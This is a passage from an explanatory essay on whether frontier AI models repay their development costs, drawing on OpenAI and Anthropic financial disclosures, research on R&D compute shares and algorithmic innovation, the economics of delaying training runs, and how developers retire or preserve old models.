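| A tenth of the four months' spending | $0.5 billion | $4.00 |
| Half of it | $2.5 billion | $0.80 |
| All of it | $5 billion | $0.40 |
| Eight months' spending at the same rate | $10 billion | $0.20 |

The top row shows roughly what happens if GPT-5 is charged only for its final training run, assuming that run took the same share of R&D spending as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024. GPT-5 breaks even if it is charged about 40% of the four months' R&D spending. A chief executive can therefore truthfully call a model profitable by charging it for little besides its own training. But the same rule would have to apply to every model, which would leave most of the R&D spending unassigned.

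### Company accounts for 2025 and 2026

Company-wide accounts avoid this problem because they include all R&D spending. If models earn most of their money in the year after their development, the money left over from running models this year should exceed last year's R&D spending.

Two sets of accounts have become public since the GPT-5 estimate. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports on OpenAI documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. Anthropic published its own figures in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* sets out its costs for the first half of 2026, and Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives the totals for 2025. In billions of dollars:

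| | Revenue | Cost of serving customers | Left over | Earlier spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 | 7.50 | 5.57 | 7.81 (R&D in 2024) | 0.71 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.29 | 2.38 | 13.91 | 12.65 (all operating expenses in 2025) | 1.10 |

OpenAI's models did not earn back their R&D costs. What was left in 2025 covered 71% of the previous year's R&D, and OpenAI spent all of it on sales and marketing, which cost $5.73 billion. Some of that marketing expense may be the cost of running ChatGPT for free users, as Sevilla and colleagues suspect of similar figures for early 2025. They estimated OpenAI's 2025 R&D at $15 billion, but it came to $19.18 billion, so GPT-5 probably earned back even less than 40 cents per dollar.

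Anthropic did much better. In the first half of 2026 it earned enough, after serving costs, to cover everything it had spent in 2025, including that year's serving costs and salaries. After also subtracting partner fees and marketing, it kept 66% of its revenue, or about $10.8 billion, which is more than the $7.33 billion it spent on all compute in 2025. But Anthropic developed some of the models it sold in early 2026 during those same six months, when it spent at least another $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. If both that spending and all of 2025's compute count as the cost of the models on sale by June, Anthropic had not yet earned it back.

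In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept only 12% of its revenue after serving costs, or about $140 million, and spent at least $1.2 billion on R&D compute. Over the next year, its revenue grew 14-fold while its serving costs grew 2.3-fold. The claim that models repay their costs was therefore much closer to true for Anthropic in 2026 than for either company in 2025.

Anthropic also nearly covered the cost of its next models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company made its first operating profit, almost $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, it lost $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The $80.7 billion net loss reported in headlines for the first half of the year is misleading here, because $72.4 billion of it came from a rise in the value of notes that investors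 can exchange for shares, not from spending.

Anthropic's cash gives a rough limit on how much of investors' money could have been wasted on older Claude models. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic had therefore spent about $9.4 billion more on all its models up to then than customers had paid for them, not counting the shares it gave to staff.

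These good results may not last. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss. Anthropic ordered most of its present computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, before demand surged. Demand then exceeded capacity, which raised its revenue per dollar of compute. It has since ordered far more, and Observer reports that its commitments total $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The latter is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If growth stalls, the 2027 models could fail to repay their costs even if the 2025 models did.

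Smaller developers are much further from recovering what they spent on R&D compute. Epoch AI lists revenue of $53 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, with $38 million spent on inference compute and $142 million on R&D compute. For Z.ai in the first half of that year, it lists revenue of $27 million, with $9 million spent on inference compute and $183 million on R&D compute. Each company's revenue after inference covered about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in the same period.

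A model that loses money for its developer can still benefit other people by more than it cost. Customers paid OpenAI about $6 billion during GPT-5's four months, presumably because they expected to gain at least that much, and hundreds of millions of others used ChatGPT for free. Competition between developers moves money from shareholders to users in this way, but it also shortens each model's life. If every developer stopped training new models, customers would use the existing ones for longer, and developers would have more time to recover their costs.

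### What the rest of the R&D compute bought

Developers get more than money from R&D, and most R&D compute is not used for the final training of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

The two Chinese companies disclosed their total R&D compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about three months later, since developers pay for training before a release. They estimated the cost of each final run from its compute:

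cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that training achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They assumed a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for most models, a utilisation of 15–35% in pre-training, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Under these assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs to find the likely range for each share.

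The shares are therefore less precise than their decimal places imply. MiniMax's depends especially on the video model Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost $5 million or $51 million. All three shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to study the results, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Even with these limitations, final runs were a minority of the cost at all three companies.

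The companies used the rest of the compute to run experiments at various sizes, generate text with models, test ideas before a final run, and train models they never released. At OpenAI in 2024, this work accounted for about $4.5 billion of the $5 billion spent. If OpenAI had deleted every model it released from that $5 billion of computing, it would have lost what about $500 million of it produced, but kept its datasets, its software and what its researchers had learned. Developers also learn from the final runs. For example, training OpenAI Five produced the settings for Rerun.

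Only part of the $4.5 billion bought lasting knowledge, because some of it paid for failed jobs and some findings stop being useful when the design changes. Competitors also learn from published papers, from rumours, or from seeing that something is possible. This makes the research less valuable to the company that paid for it but more valuable to everyone else.

Secrecy is a more plausible source of waste than replacing old models. If companies don't publish their failed experiments, others may pay to repeat them. No public figures show how often this happens.

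### Whether developers could have skipped the large models

Developers might have learned the same things from small models without building the large ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he added up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the total speed of the chips, because some methods take little arithmetic to test but need many chips at once.

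| Method | Purpose | Total compute (FLOP) | Speed of chips (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Network design | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals between layers steady | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Calculates attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's training data structures among chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

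The original Transformer experiments used about as much compute as nanochat's January 2026 run and needed only a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no training compute because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers only had to check that they worked.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. He wanted to know whether governments could slow progress by restricting compute, and he concluded that such limits would be unlikely to slow it dramatically. These figures also suggest that developers could have found many of today's methods without training anything larger than GPT-2.

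The count does not measure how much each method saved. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to two changes. One was the Transformer, which falls easily within the limit. The other was rebalancing the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which DeepMind tested by training Chinchilla with about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, hundreds of times GPT-2's compute.

Barnett also counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method. He leaves out failed attempts and tests of the method in larger models, which he thinks may often take much more compute. DeepSeek's two trial models for multi-token prediction, for example, took roughly 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. On the other hand, the researchers probably used more compute than they needed, since with less available they would probably have designed smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

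The argument for large models is that some methods behave differently at different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run, and optimizers that look excellent in small models can lose most of their advantage in larger ones. A developer who tested only small models would keep some methods that fail in larger ones and reject others that would have worked. Finding out which methods work also takes increasing amounts of compute. Among methods that needed more than negligible compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 if the trend continued. Even that would be one-tenth to one-hundredth of the compute used to train a frontier model in 2025.

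Barnett's catalogue doesn't include post-training, where some methods need a capable model before they work at all. In the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 of its answers are equally wrong. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has an 81% chance of getting at least one of the 16 right. At 1% the chance is 15%, and at 0.1% it is 1.6%. Researchers who had only GPT-2 would have had little reason to pursue this method for hard mathematics. The method depends on a model's ability rather than its size, so researchers could also use it on small models once better text and distillation had made them good enough.

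The evidence suggests that developers needed some of the large models they trained, but not that they needed all of them. Inventing a method often takes little compute, but testing whether it works at scale takes much more. One company's large run can settle the question for everyone if the company publishes the result. When several companies train similar models in secret, each has to learn much of the same thing for itself.

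### Waiting for cheaper methods

A developer can also save money by training the same model later. The calculation of the longest worthwhile training run applied this idea to a fixed deadline, but a developer can also postpone the deadline. A four-month delay saves 31% of the cost of a run if the compute required falls 3-fold a year, and 54% if it falls 10-fold.

For a run that costs $370 million, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, the delay would save about $114 million at the slower rate or $198 million at the faster one. OpenAI's gross profit in GPT-5's four months was about $2 billion. The company would have kept some of that profit by selling its older models, but losing a tenth of it would have wiped out the whole saving, even at the faster rate. Waiting makes sense mainly when customers would hardly notice the delay, and a company whose competitors release new models every few weeks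 cannot count on that.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its business depends on continuing to develop the most capable models. It also warns that a training run can fail, according to Financial Express. A company that waits avoids some of that risk because it can see what worked for others.

MiniMax and Z.ai have partly followed this strategy. In the periods Denain and Wu studied, they spent $141 million and $216 million on R&D compute, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. They were still unprofitable, because their revenue was also far smaller. This is weak evidence against waiting, because the two companies differ from OpenAI in many other ways, including their main market.

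Waiting for cheaper methods also works only if others keep developing them. The 3-fold or 10-fold annual fall in requirements comes from researchers who develop new methods and companies that train models to test them. If every developer postponed its large runs for a year, far fewer new methods would appear. Each company would prefer its competitors to pay for the experiments, but none wants to lose the market to them while it waits.

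An agreement among developers to slow down could change this, since no company would lose customers to a faster competitor. In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly, for reasons of safety rather than cost. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A slower pace would also give each model more time to earn back its cost, though customers would wait longer for better models.

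### What developers do with withdrawn models

According to vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost*, Anthropic calls a model "deprecated" while existing customers can still use it and "retired" once nobody can, but OpenAI uses "deprecated" for models no longer available. The essay also lists reasons for retiring a model besides the arrival of a better one. An old model may repeat copyrighted text from its training data or lack safeguards that the developer now considers necessary.

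In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all models it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to keep the models available to customers.

Storing a model costs far less than keeping it ready to answer questions. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 1.6 terabytes. At about 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for online storage, one copy costs less than $400 a year. Keeping the model ready requires chips that sit idle whenever nobody is using it. One machine with eight H100 chips costs about $210,000 a year at the $24 an hour that Karpathy paid for nanochat, and a model of this size would need more than one machine.

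Even so, the chips would be a small expense for a large developer. Fifty old models on five such machines each would cost about $53 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of what OpenAI spent on R&D in 2025. The engineers' time may be the bigger obstacle. Whenever they change the software that runs the company's models, they have to make sure that every old model still works or maintain a separate version for the old ones. They could package each model with its original software, but they would still have to fix security faults and adapt the package to new chips. Loading a model only when somebody asks for it would require fewer chips, but users would face long waits and the engineers would have more work.

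When a model is replaced, users lose a tool whose behaviour they know. A company that has built a product around one model has to test the product again with another, and a replacement with higher scores can still do worse on that company's task. Some artists use old image generators because they like the strange pictures, which newer models no longer produce.

Once a model is retired, researchers can't repeat published experiments on it, run new tests on it, or find out whether it already had a bias they discover in a current model. vale.rocks gives the example of the model behind ChatGPT's launch in 2022. That model changed public opinion about AI more than almost any other, and nobody outside OpenAI can now use it. Retirement also makes efficiency harder to compare, because new tests of GPT-4.5 would need OpenAI's cooperation, whereas anyone can still measure GPT-2.

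In a 2024 article, Johnson and Obradovich proposed that developers run outdated models on request and charge users the cost. An essay on vale.rocks gives three reasons this might not work: companies have little reason to offer such a service, few researchers could afford it, and a company could refuse access to a journalist who was investigating it. The essay argues instead for publishing old weights, which would let other people preserve and run the models. But developers have reasons to refuse this too. A retired model may contain methods that its successors still use, so publishing it could help competitors, and anyone who downloaded a model without modern safeguards could misuse it.
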